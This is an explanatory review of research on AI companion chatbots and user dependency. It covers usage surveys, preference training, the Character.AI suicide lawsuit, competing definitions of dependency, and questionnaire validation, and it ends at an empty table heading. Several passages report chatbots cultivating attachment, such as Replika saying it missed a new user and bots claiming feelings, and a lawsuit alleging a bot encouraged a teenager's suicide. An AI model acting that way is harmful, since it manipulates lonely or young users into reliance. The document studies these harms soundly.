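# Measuring and reducing user dependency on AI companions and chatbots

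## AI companions and the concern about dependency

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies sell chatbots for that purpose, but many people use a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some users credit their companions with easing loneliness, and some with holding off thoughts of suicide. The concern is that users may become dependent, meaning that their reliance becomes hard to control, shuts out other support, or damages their autonomy or daily life. Researchers have only begun in the last few years to test by experiment whether chatbots cause dependency and what developers could change to prevent it.

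### Companion apps and general assistants

Replika, which launched in 2017, is one of the best-known dedicated companion apps. Its users build a single character and keep returning to it. They can write a backstory that serves as the character's memories and choose the type of relationship, though some types, such as partner or spouse, cost money. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reported that such apps usually cost 10 to 20 dollars a month in 2025 and that more than half a billion people had downloaded products of this kind.

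On Character.AI, users can chat with characters made by other users (fictional heroes, romantic partners, mentors, therapists) or create their own by specifying a name, personality and rules of behaviour. Many people use the site to play out stories, but they may keep returning for companionship. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the site. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, yet 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in their own words.

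General assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude do not come with a preset romantic partner or best friend, but their ability to converse fluently at any hour seems to be enough for people to use them as companions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a May 2026 survey of Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. About a fifth of these users had given their chatbot a name. In the previous six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI. A study or law that covers only dedicated companion apps will therefore miss most of these users.

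### How common such use is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best British figure, from a census-matched survey of 2,028 adults that preceded a large randomized trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems were again the most common. Of these users, 68% had used one such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

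American figures look lower at first. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use chatbots. One adult in ten uses them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. Among adults under 30, one in five gets emotional support from them.

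The Elon survey put AI companionship at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven purposes, including entertainment, which two-thirds of the group reported. Only a fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The two surveys differ more in how they define companionship than in what they found Americans doing.

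Published figures for teenagers range from 12% to 72%, and question wording probably explains much of that spread too. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, 12% said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, from Common Sense Media, reports the 72% figure, which includes everyone who had tried an AI companion even once. In the same Common Sense Media survey, about one teenager in three had used one for social interaction or relationships, which included role-play and conversation practice.

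Newer surveys fall in between. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, but only 5% of all the children surveyed said they would go to a chatbot first with such a problem.

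None of these surveys counted dependent users. The closest measure is a question about going without AI. In the Common Sense Media survey, 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, expected a month without it to be hard. But "AI" included search summaries and homework help, so the figures don't distinguish children who dread writing essays unaided from those who dread losing a confidant. Of the adults in the Elon survey, 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot" and 36% would not miss it at all.

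### How developers train a chatbot

Current chatbots are built on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers first set the weights at random. They then show the model an enormous quantity of text, piece by piece, and after each prediction adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant because it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations in which a helpful assistant replies to a user.

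Preference training comes last. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices, the developers train a separate model to predict them by giving every reply a score. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

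If two replies have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. If reply A leads by one point, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes replies, the scoring model rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Training usually also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If raters tend to choose warm replies, the chatbot becomes warmer without anyone having to write a rule such as "be warm".

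The raters, though, judge a reply or a short exchange. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions and then release them into long-term use. Suppose a woman writes late one evening that her sister has let her down again. A sympathetic answer that takes her side is kind, and most raters would probably choose it. If she gets a similar answer on ninety evenings and never calls her sister, the answers together may have had an effect that none of them had alone, but no rater saw them all.

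The model's weights do not change during those three months unless the company releases an update, but the text it works from grows as earlier messages accumulate and, in many products, so do stored notes about the user. By the ninetieth evening, the woman has changed, and the chatbot is responding to a history of confidences that its raters never saw.

Safety tests that grade single replies have the same blind spot. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviour relevant to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' individual messages.

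### Why surveys cannot settle the cause

Young people who use AI more are lonelier. In the Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Gallup found that those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American pupils and found worse mental health among those who turned to AI when in distress. The researchers behind all three surveys warn against concluding that chatbots make people lonely.

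Daily chatbot users could be lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people have more reason to want someone to talk to. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 lonely people and 1,000 who are not, if 400 of the lonely people and 200 of the others chatted every day, 67% of daily users would be lonely, compared with 43% of everyone else. That 24-point gap is slightly larger than the real one in the Common Sense Media survey. A third factor, such as a recent move to a new town, could produce the same pattern by making people both lonelier and freer in the evenings.

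Statistical adjustment helps only with factors that researchers measured, and results can depend on how they define use. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being, while those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being. Surveys of companion users are also limited by self-selection, since respondents choose whether to take part.

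In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the same model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking version invites a social bond, for example by claiming to have feelings or a personal life. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, those assigned to the relationship-seeking versions were more attached to them, by more than chance would explain. This difference can be attributed to the version because random assignment spreads lonely people, people who have just moved house, and every unmeasured trait about evenly over the five groups.

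This holds only for what the researchers randomized. In a trial of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, heavier users were lonelier and socialized less. But the participants decided for themselves how much to chat, so that comparison is no stronger than one from a survey. A trial that varies the chatbot also doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest young people in poor mental health seek out AI, and that using it may then worsen their mental health.

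### How dependency became a public issue

In 2023 the companion app Soulmate shut down after giving its users a few days' warning. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, used that time to set up a study. Dozens of users wrote to her, many in deep grief. They knew the companion was a program but said their feelings were real. In the same year Italy's data-protection regulator temporarily barred Replika, mainly out of concern for children. Critics also objected to how such apps tried to win users' affection. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika to see what it was like, received a message within two minutes that said it missed her and offered a selfie.

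*Garcia v. Character Technologies* made dependency a matter for courts and legislatures. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI. Her suit alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot imitating Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, had experienced it as a romantic partner and had withdrawn from his offline life. It also alleged that the chatbot had encouraged him shortly before he died. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) described the suit as one of the first in the United States to accuse an AI company of failing to protect children from psychological harm.

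On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not publish the terms. No jury weighed the evidence, so the case does not establish whether the chatbot caused the death.

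The case had consequences well before it ended. Character.AI introduced a separate version for teenagers, notices telling under-18s how long they had spent on the platform, and more prominent statements that the character is not a real person. Legislators in New York and California proposed repeating that reminder every few hours. Lawsuits over teenagers' use of general assistants followed, including against OpenAI. By June 2026, 39% of American adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they do more to help, according to a Pew survey summarized in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

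### Model behaviour, amount of use and dependency

Remedies like these have different aims. A disclaimer changes what the user reads, and a notice about time is meant to change how long the user stays. The people who proposed them presumably wanted fewer users to become dependent, which is a separate outcome from both.

Model behaviour is what the chatbot writes, such as a claim to have missed the user or a suggestion to call a friend. A developer can measure it without users by sending the model test messages and grading the replies. The amount of use is the number of minutes, messages or days, which the company has in its records. Dependency is a condition of the person. To measure it, researchers have to ask users whether they can stop and what their chatbot use has displaced, or look for evidence of this in what users write, preferably more than once over several months.

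Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. A developer may train a model never to say that it missed anyone, and a user may still talk to it for three hours a night. If a daily limit halves his time on one app, he may spend the rest on another. He may also get better without using the chatbot any less, if he still talks to it for an hour each evening but can now skip that hour when a friend invites him out.

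## How dependency differs from heavy use, attachment and benefit

Hours of use cannot define dependency if a user can become less dependent without chatting any less. Researchers have proposed several definitions of dependency, and they disagree about which of the following four imaginary people has a problem. A woman whose illness keeps her at home talks to a chatbot every day and feels better for it. A novelist spends five hours a day in roleplay with his characters. A student cannot send a text message without first asking a chatbot whether it sounds right. A man grieves when a company withdraws the model he has talked to for a year.

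### The components model

The most widely used framework comes from Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University who studies gambling and other behavioural addictions. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, defines an addiction as any behaviour that has six components. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, looked for these components in 318 posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. They found examples of all six:

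- Salience: the activity becomes the most important thing in the person's life and fills their thoughts even when they are doing something else. One teenager had considered a character to be a girlfriend for months and thought about her all day.
- Mood modification: the person uses the activity for a high, or to feel calm or numb. One teenager went to bots for comfort and to hear that they believed in him or her.
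- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of the activity to get the same effect. One teenager had gone from occasional to daily use while sinking into depression, and another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when unable to do it. One had deleted the app but still thought about the characters every day and felt guilty of abandoning them.
- Conflict: the activity clashes with other people, with work or hobbies, or with the person's own wishes. One spent every break and lunch on Character.AI and had skipped classes for it.
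- Relapse: the person returns to the old pattern after a period of control. One had deleted the app countless times and reinstalled it whenever he or she felt low.

Griffiths (2019) wrote that nobody should class a behaviour as an addiction without evidence of all six components. Namvarpour and colleagues counted components across posts, so their study shows that each component occurs in at least one teenager, but not how many teenagers had all six. Only 15 posts described relapse, which is one of the six. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums and contains the closest thing to a complete case. One user reported every component except tolerance. This user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said that doing anything other than chatting made their chest hurt.

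The model also fits less well when researchers apply it to relationships. Namvarpour and colleagues counted 43 posts about feeling attached to a bot as evidence of salience, and 22 posts from teenagers upset by changes to the site as evidence of withdrawal. But a teenager can feel attached to a character without thinking about it all day, and can be upset by a change to the site without being addicted.

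### Enthusiasm and impairment

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object that applying addiction criteria to chatbot use turns ordinary enthusiasm into illness. Researchers had already developed at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues see a repeat of earlier moral panics about new technology, and they fear unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. Before anyone calls chatbot use addictive, they want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (being unable to manage ordinary life). They found no such evidence in the existing research.

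The best support for their objection comes from research on social media. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, gave two popular addiction questionnaires to 2,761 pupils in Spain. Salience and tolerance separated statistically from the other four components. Pupils who scored high on those four tended to be more depressed, anxious and lonely, while salience and tolerance were associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and with greater satisfaction with life. A girl who thinks about social media all day because her friends are there could easily score high on both salience and tolerance.

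*Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (Maurage, Billieux and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 190,335 pupils in 40 countries and found the same split in most regions. Salience and tolerance had almost no relation to sleep problems or psychological complaints, though the relation was weak for the other items as well. The split may not hold for chatbots, but a total score of all six components could label some contented users as addicts. Mood modification can be as ordinary as phoning a friend after a bad day. According to *How much online pornography is too much?*, a comparison of two questionnaires, some researchers consider it too common to tell addicted people from anyone else.

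The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control over gaming, giving it increasing priority over other activities, and continuing to play despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months, but it does not include tolerance.

Shen and colleagues reply that their Reddit users describe the harm the critics could not find. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 63 described conflict with other parts of life and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. Of the 318 posts by teenagers, 40 described neglecting responsibilities, friends or self-care. One teenager described lying in bed, skipping meals and losing sleep over the stories, and another used to get straight A's but no longer had the drive to do anything.

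These accounts are good evidence that some users are impaired, but they cannot show how many. Namvarpour and colleagues found their posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". Zhu, Coifman and Jin found in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) that difficulty with self-regulation was the most common theme in 2,428 Reddit posts, but one of the two forums they studied was r/ChatbotAddiction. A post also cannot establish what caused the trouble, since the former straight-A student may have been depressed before turning to the chatbot.

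### Wanting and liking

Many of the people trying to quit do not seem to be enjoying themselves. One teenager felt anxious whenever away from a bot, and then felt bad while chatting because the bot was fake. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review their 1993 theory of how a person can crave something without enjoying it much. The theory separates wanting, the motivational pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of consuming it. The brain's mesolimbic dopamine systems produce the wanting but not the liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes these systems more sensitive for a long time. The pull of the drug then grows without the drug becoming more pleasant, so a person may keep taking it despite enjoying it little.

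Dependency could be defined as a widening gap between how strongly someone wants the next conversation and how much they enjoy it. Under this definition, an enthusiast who chats for hours and loves it would not count as dependent. Researchers could look for the gap by asking users about both after each session, and a randomized trial could show whether the chatbot's behaviour widens it.

There are reasons to apply the theory cautiously, though. It began as an account of drug addiction, and Robinson and Berridge discuss its role in behavioural addictions as a possibility. The teenager who felt bad while chatting may have been ashamed. People also have good reasons to want some things they don't enjoy, such as news of a sick parent. And a user whose schoolwork is collapsing may still enjoy all the time they spend chatting.

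### Overreliance without harm

Research on decision aids has a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether the user accepts a wrong answer from the computer. Nguyen and colleagues point out that emotional support has no equivalent test. A threshold based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much comfort is too much, so they set it where reliance becomes compulsive (the user finds it hard to disengage), exclusive (the user puts the chatbot ahead of human relationships) or autonomy-reducing (the user hands over important judgements to it). Any one of these is enough, whereas Griffiths requires all six of his components.

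Nguyen and colleagues also separate overreliance, which is a way of using the chatbot, from relational harm, which is a result of using it. A woman might ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel with her partner for a year while the relationship stays sound. Another user might be badly upset by a single conversation without relying on the chatbot at all. Separating the two lets researchers test whether overreliance leads to harm. If the definition of dependency already includes impairment, as Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux would like, the link is true by definition. But Nguyen and colleagues do not keep the two entirely separate, since their list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment".

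### Instrumental and relational dependency

Dependency can also be instrumental or relational. Instrumental dependency means needing a chatbot for tasks, such as writing an email or choosing a course, while relational dependency means needing it emotionally, for company or comfort. The LLM-D12 questionnaire scores the two separately.

Young adults seem to think first of instrumental dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a general-purpose chatbot at least weekly. Participants described AI dependence as a combination of using AI chronically, relying on it for efficiency, and delegating work to it. The 74 who considered themselves dependent typically answered 5 out of 5 when asked whether they used chatbots to make life easier, but 2 when asked whether they used them to manage feelings.

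These 74 people described themselves as dependent but did not score as dependent on existing measures. They may have used the word loosely, as someone might say they are dependent on a car. But participants also linked AI dependence to fading abilities and a sense of inadequacy, which suggests that scales modelled on addiction miss real aspects of dependence.

### Three patterns in users' accounts

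Shen and colleagues sorted the entries by what the users were doing. The largest group, with 125 entries, was escapist roleplay. These users were so immersed in stories they had created, often with several characters, that the stories interfered with their lives. Some already had a history of maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. One user had built a perfect world and controlled everything in it.

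Another 86 entries described pseudosocial companionship, in which the user is attached to a chatbot as if it were a real person. Loneliness was common in these entries. One user had moved away, gone years without kind human contact, and cried at the chatbot's replies.

Only 13 entries described compulsive questioning, which Shen and colleagues call the "epistemic rabbit hole". These users kept asking open-ended questions and told themselves they were being productive. One user decided to stop after noticing headaches and brain fog.

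The patterns overlap, and the researchers had to choose a primary one for mixed cases. Roleplay is also hard to classify as instrumental or relational dependency, because a user may care more about the plot than about any character in it. But the distinction may matter for treatment. Among people who reported trying to make real connections, doing so helped all four companion users and none of the three roleplayers. Hobbies and other outlets, such as drawing or writing stories without AI, helped in 18 of 19 roleplay cases. These results are at most suggestive because so few people were involved.

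### Where the definitions disagree

Applied to the four imaginary people, the definitions give these answers:

| Is this person dependent? | All six components | Functional impairment | Wanting exceeds liking | Compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housebound woman | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Novelist | No | Not if his work and family are fine | Only if the enjoyment fades | Only if he cannot stop |
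| Student | No | Hard to see | Probably | Yes |
| Grieving man | No | Only if the grief persists | No | Unclear |

The housebound woman uses the chatbot to lift her mood, and it may well be the most important part of her day. Nothing else in her life has suffered, so she has at most two of Griffiths's components and no impairment. She is harder to classify under the definition from Nguyen and colleagues. If the chatbot is her main source of comfort, her reliance looks exclusive, but her illness, not the chatbot, took away the alternatives. Starting to turn visitors away would be stronger evidence of dependency.

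The novelist thinks about his characters all day (salience), and his sessions have grown longer (tolerance). Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues found that these two components went with better mood among Spanish pupils. He simply enjoys his job if he finishes his chapters and has dinner with his family, but he fits the escapist pattern if he has abandoned the book and has tried and failed to stay away from the roleplay. His transcripts might look much the same in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues excluded conversations that consisted only of storytelling, because a line written for a character need not express the user's own feelings. This exclusion is sensible, but it leaves out the largest group that Shen and colleagues found.

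The student may spend only ten minutes a day with the chatbot. She does not think about it between messages, and her grades are fine. A measure of time would not identify her as dependent, and neither would the components model, even if she gets anxious when she cannot ask. Impairment is hard to see while the chatbot is available, because her friends receive good texts. But she has handed over a judgement she needs many times a day, so her use is autonomy-reducing. Her dependency looks instrumental because she asks for help with wording, but she is also delegating decisions about how to treat her friends.

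The man's grief fits Griffiths's description of withdrawal, which covers any unpleasant feeling when a person cannot engage in the activity. Some of Soulmate's users reported anxiety and sleep problems as well as grief. Bereaved people have the same symptoms, but we don't call them addicted to the person who died. Nguyen and colleagues list distress after a disruption among the possible signs of overreliance, but say attachment is not a problem in itself. His grief is good evidence of attachment. To judge whether he was dependent, one would need to know how he lived before the model disappeared, including whether he could go away for a weekend without it and whether he confided in anyone else.

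### Dependency that a person endorses

The housebound woman might agree that she depends on her chatbot and be glad of it. Similarly, one of the teenagers on Reddit asked about their time on Character.AI, "if it brings me joy, is it actually a bad thing?"

Griffiths distinguishes primary addicts, who love an activity for its own sake, from secondary addicts, who use it to escape from some other problem. Primary addicts, whom another researcher calls "happy addicts", feel no ambivalence and do not try to change. Griffiths argues that secondary addicts are easier to treat because the addiction should fade once the other problem is solved. Some of the teenagers fit the description of secondary addicts. In 18 posts, they described using Character.AI less after making friends, starting a relationship or finding other things to do.

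Griffiths's main example of a happy addict is the workaholic, who carefully plans a working life that ruins a marriage. He thinks such a person has lost prudence rather than control. This is hard to reconcile with his own six components of addiction, which include relapse, because someone who has never tried to stop cannot relapse. He also concedes that a workaholic who has never tried to work less may be unable to.

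A user's endorsement of her habit should therefore carry weight only under four conditions. She should know what she is losing to the habit, including friendships that have lapsed gradually. She should be able to stop for a while, which she can test by taking a week off. She should also reach the judgement herself, so if the student asks her chatbot whether she relies on it too much, its answer does not settle the matter. Finally, she should reconsider the question from time to time, because Griffiths found that some adolescent gamblers started out loving the activity and later used it to escape.

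An adult who meets these conditions is dependent in the everyday sense, but it is hard to say what is wrong with that. Nguyen and colleagues warn that labelling such people as dependent can impose assumptions about how they should seek support, especially when they have few other options. This argument is weaker for a 14-year-old, who is still learning how to make friends and may not know what he or she is missing.

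Even a dependency that passes every test leaves the user exposed to the developer's decisions. If the developer shuts down the housebound woman's chatbot next month, she will lose most of her companionship at once. That risk is a good reason for the developer to give her long notice and help her prepare, but no reason to make her chat less now.

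## Questionnaires that score dependency

Researchers need to score dependency to find out whether a change to a chatbot reduces it. Most use a questionnaire, also called a scale, in which users rate statements about themselves. Many of these scales are improvised. The review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* lists ten studies that relied on the researchers' own questions, only three of which used factor analysis to check which questions belonged together. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counted at least seven scales for chatbots and judged them all to be at an early stage of validation. None of the chatbot scales described here has a cut-off checked against clinical interviews or evidence that its scores fall when a user gets better (sensitivity to change).

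### From a pool of statements to a scale

Researchers begin by writing more statements than they need. For the LLM-D12 questionnaire, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) wrote 26 statements on four themes: personal relevance, companionship, productivity and decision-making. They tested the statements on 27 people, reworded some, and then analysed answers from 526 British users on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

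Yankouskaya and colleagues checked whether people who seemed more dependent overall also agreed more with each statement. Seven statements failed, all of them reverse-worded so that agreeing meant less dependency. One of these was about spending no more time on the chatbot than necessary. Only one reverse-worded statement passed. The researchers interpreted these failures as a sign that dependency on language models differs from internet addiction, but respondents often misread reverse-worded statements, so the wording may explain the result.

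Factor analysis looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike, and attributes each group to an underlying factor. In its simplest form, the model for each statement is:

answer = loading × factor + everything else

If the answers and the factor are both standardized, the square of a statement's loading is the share of the variation in answers that the factor explains. In LLM-D12, a statement about feeling less alone had a loading of 0.94, so the factor explains about 89% of the variation. A statement about finding tasks more rewarding with the chatbot had a loading of 0.57, so the share is 32%.

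Exploratory factor analysis suggests how many factors underlie the answers to a questionnaire. Confirmatory factor analysis then tests whether a model with those factors can reproduce the correlations between answers, ideally in different people. Yankouskaya and colleagues ran each analysis on a different half of their sample. Their four themes were reduced to two factors with six statements each, which they named instrumental and relationship dependency. The model scored 0.96 on the comparative fit index, where 0.90 is usually acceptable and 1 is perfect.

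Not every scale fits the data well enough to pass. In *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish*, Tiring and İslamoğlu (2026) obtained a fit value of only 0.82 with 301 adults. They still called the scale valid, even though they had used the same people for both analyses, which normally inflates the fit.

### Consistency and stability

A scale has high internal consistency if people answer its statements in similar ways. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. If all statements vary about equally, it depends only on the number of statements, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

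alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers can raise alpha by making a scale longer or by asking nearly the same thing twice. If the statements have an average correlation of 0.3 with each other, five give an alpha of 0.68 and twenty give 0.90. The relationship half of LLM-D12 has an alpha of 0.91, but two of its six statements open with the same words about feeling less alone, and these two have the highest loadings. The Turkish scale also had an alpha of 0.91, despite its poor fit.

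Alpha also depends on who answers and how the questions are worded. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 users of companion chatbots with a scale adapted from one for problematic internet use. The alpha they quoted, 0.91, came from the original internet scale, so it is weak evidence of how consistently people answered the questions about chatbots.

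To measure test-retest stability, researchers give the same people the same questionnaire twice, perhaps two weeks apart, and correlate the scores. If scores change when nothing in people's lives has changed, a later drop in a trial may be noise. Vasiliu reports good stability for the original Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which its developers tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. LLM-D12 has no test-retest figure because everyone answered it only once.

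### Whether the score measures dependency

A dependency score should rise with related problems, a property called convergent validity. In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 31 Chinese students who rated themselves as highly dependent, then wrote 51 statements and reduced them to 20. These cover four factors: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impact. In a new sample of 687 students, the total score correlated at 0.51 with social media addiction and 0.35 with loneliness.

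The correlation with loneliness varied by factor, though. It was 0.46 for negative impact but only 0.13 for uncontrollability. Despite its name, uncontrollability mostly combines salience and tolerance, the two components of Griffiths's model that were associated with better mood among Spanish pupils. A student can therefore get a fairly high total mainly by using the chatbot a lot and thinking about it often.

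High correlations can also come from overlapping questions. In another sample of 892 students, the negative impact factor had a correlation of 0.78 with difficulties in friendships, but that factor includes conflict with other people, so the two scores partly measure the same thing.

Evidence from other scales is mixed on whether dependency scores are linked to poor mental health. *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on an eight-statement scale (PUGAIS-8) had correlations of 0.37 to 0.41 with depression, anxiety, insomnia and short-video addiction among 19,484 Chinese pupils. Barrios, Torales and colleagues gave a different scale to 200 students in Paraguay for *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (2026). Scores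 had no significant link with depression, and a small link with anxiety disappeared once the researchers adjusted for social background and studies.

Discriminant validity means that a score is distinct from related things, such as heavy use. LLM-D12 does reasonably well on this measure. How often, where and on what device people used their chatbot, and whether they spoke to it, together explained only 16% of the variation in instrumental dependency and 19% in relationship dependency. These two factors are harder to distinguish from each other. In a standard test, a factor should explain more of the variation in its own statements than it shares with the other factor. Instrumental dependency barely passed, by 50.4% to 50.3%. Other tests separated the two more clearly, and a model with one factor fitted the data much worse than one with two.

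A scale also needs invariance: equally dependent people from different groups should give similar answers. If boys are more reluctant than girls to admit that they feel uneasy, a scale full of such statements will understate boys' dependency. Wang and colleagues tested PUGAIS-8 for invariance and found that it worked similarly across sexes, school types and age groups. Chen and colleagues found that male students scored higher than female students, but they reported no invariance results, so the difference may come from how the two groups read the questions.

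Finally, a questionnaire needs a cut-off score to identify who is dependent. To set one properly, clinicians interview a sample of users without knowing their scores and decide who is dependent. Researchers then look for the score that best separates those users from the rest. Even a good cut-off wrongly flags many people when dependency is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are dependent, and that a cut-off flags 90% of them and 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 dependent users and 95 others, so only about a third of the people it flags will be dependent.

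Wang and colleagues propose a threshold of 20.5 on their scale, which runs from 8 to 32. They used a statistical procedure to group pupils by their answers, then chose the total score that best identified the high-scoring group, which made up 7.2% of pupils. No clinician was involved, and the researchers warn that the threshold is not diagnostic, since the group and the total scores come from the same answers. Some published prevalence figures use thresholds with even less support. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents that put AI dependence at 17% and, a semester later, at 24%, but according to Wang and colleagues, that study's threshold had no formal validation.

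### The Problem Gambling Severity Index

Gambling research shows what a more mature scale looks like. Jackie Ferris and Harold Wynne published the Problem Gambling Severity Index in Canada in 2001, and researchers in many countries have since used it in population surveys. It has nine questions about the past 12 months. They cover whether the person has:

- bet more than they could afford to lose
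- needed larger bets for the same excitement
- gone back another day to win back losses
- borrowed money or sold something in order to gamble
- felt that they might have a problem
- heard criticism of their gambling from other people
- felt guilty about it
- had health problems because of it, including stress
- caused financial problems for themselves or their household.

Each answer scores 0 for "never", 1 for "sometimes", 2 for "most of the time" or 3 for "almost always". A total of 0 means no problem, 1 to 2 low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. Someone who bets every day without any of these troubles scores 0. The question about criticism also helps identify some people who do not think they have a problem. Ferris and Wynne compared scores with clinical interviews and older questionnaires.

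The index still has known weaknesses. Shawn Currie, David Hodgins and David Casey reported in 2013 that the low-risk and moderate-risk bands were hard to tell apart, and suggested redefining low risk as a score of 1 to 4. Robert Williams and Rachel Volberg compared scores with clinicians' judgements and found that a cut-off of 5 improved the index's accuracy. The 12-month window is also a problem for trials, because someone who stopped gambling three months ago still has to report the nine months before that, so their score may hardly change.

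### The chatbot scales compared

Most chatbot scales are adapted from older ones. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the criteria for internet gaming disorder. Another, which Vasiliu calls PUCAI-6, adapts the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale and has one statement for each component of Griffiths's model. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use* reports good fit for a six-item scale of this kind, reworded to cover generative AI.

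The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI's trial of ChatGPT users used the affective dependence scale, which was originally designed to measure dependence on other people. Some of its statements don't fit chatbots well. For example, one describes feeling an unbearable emptiness when the other party becomes distant, and it is unclear how a user should respond to this when the chatbot replies within seconds.

In *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) use a narrower scale of five statements, meant to separate emotional dependency from task use and time spent. They recommend the scale for screening, but their conference abstract doesn't include the statements or a cut-off score.

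All the scales in the table lack a clinically validated cut-off and proven sensitivity to change. The last column lists other gaps.

| Scale | Statements and factors | Typical content | Tested on | Reliability | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
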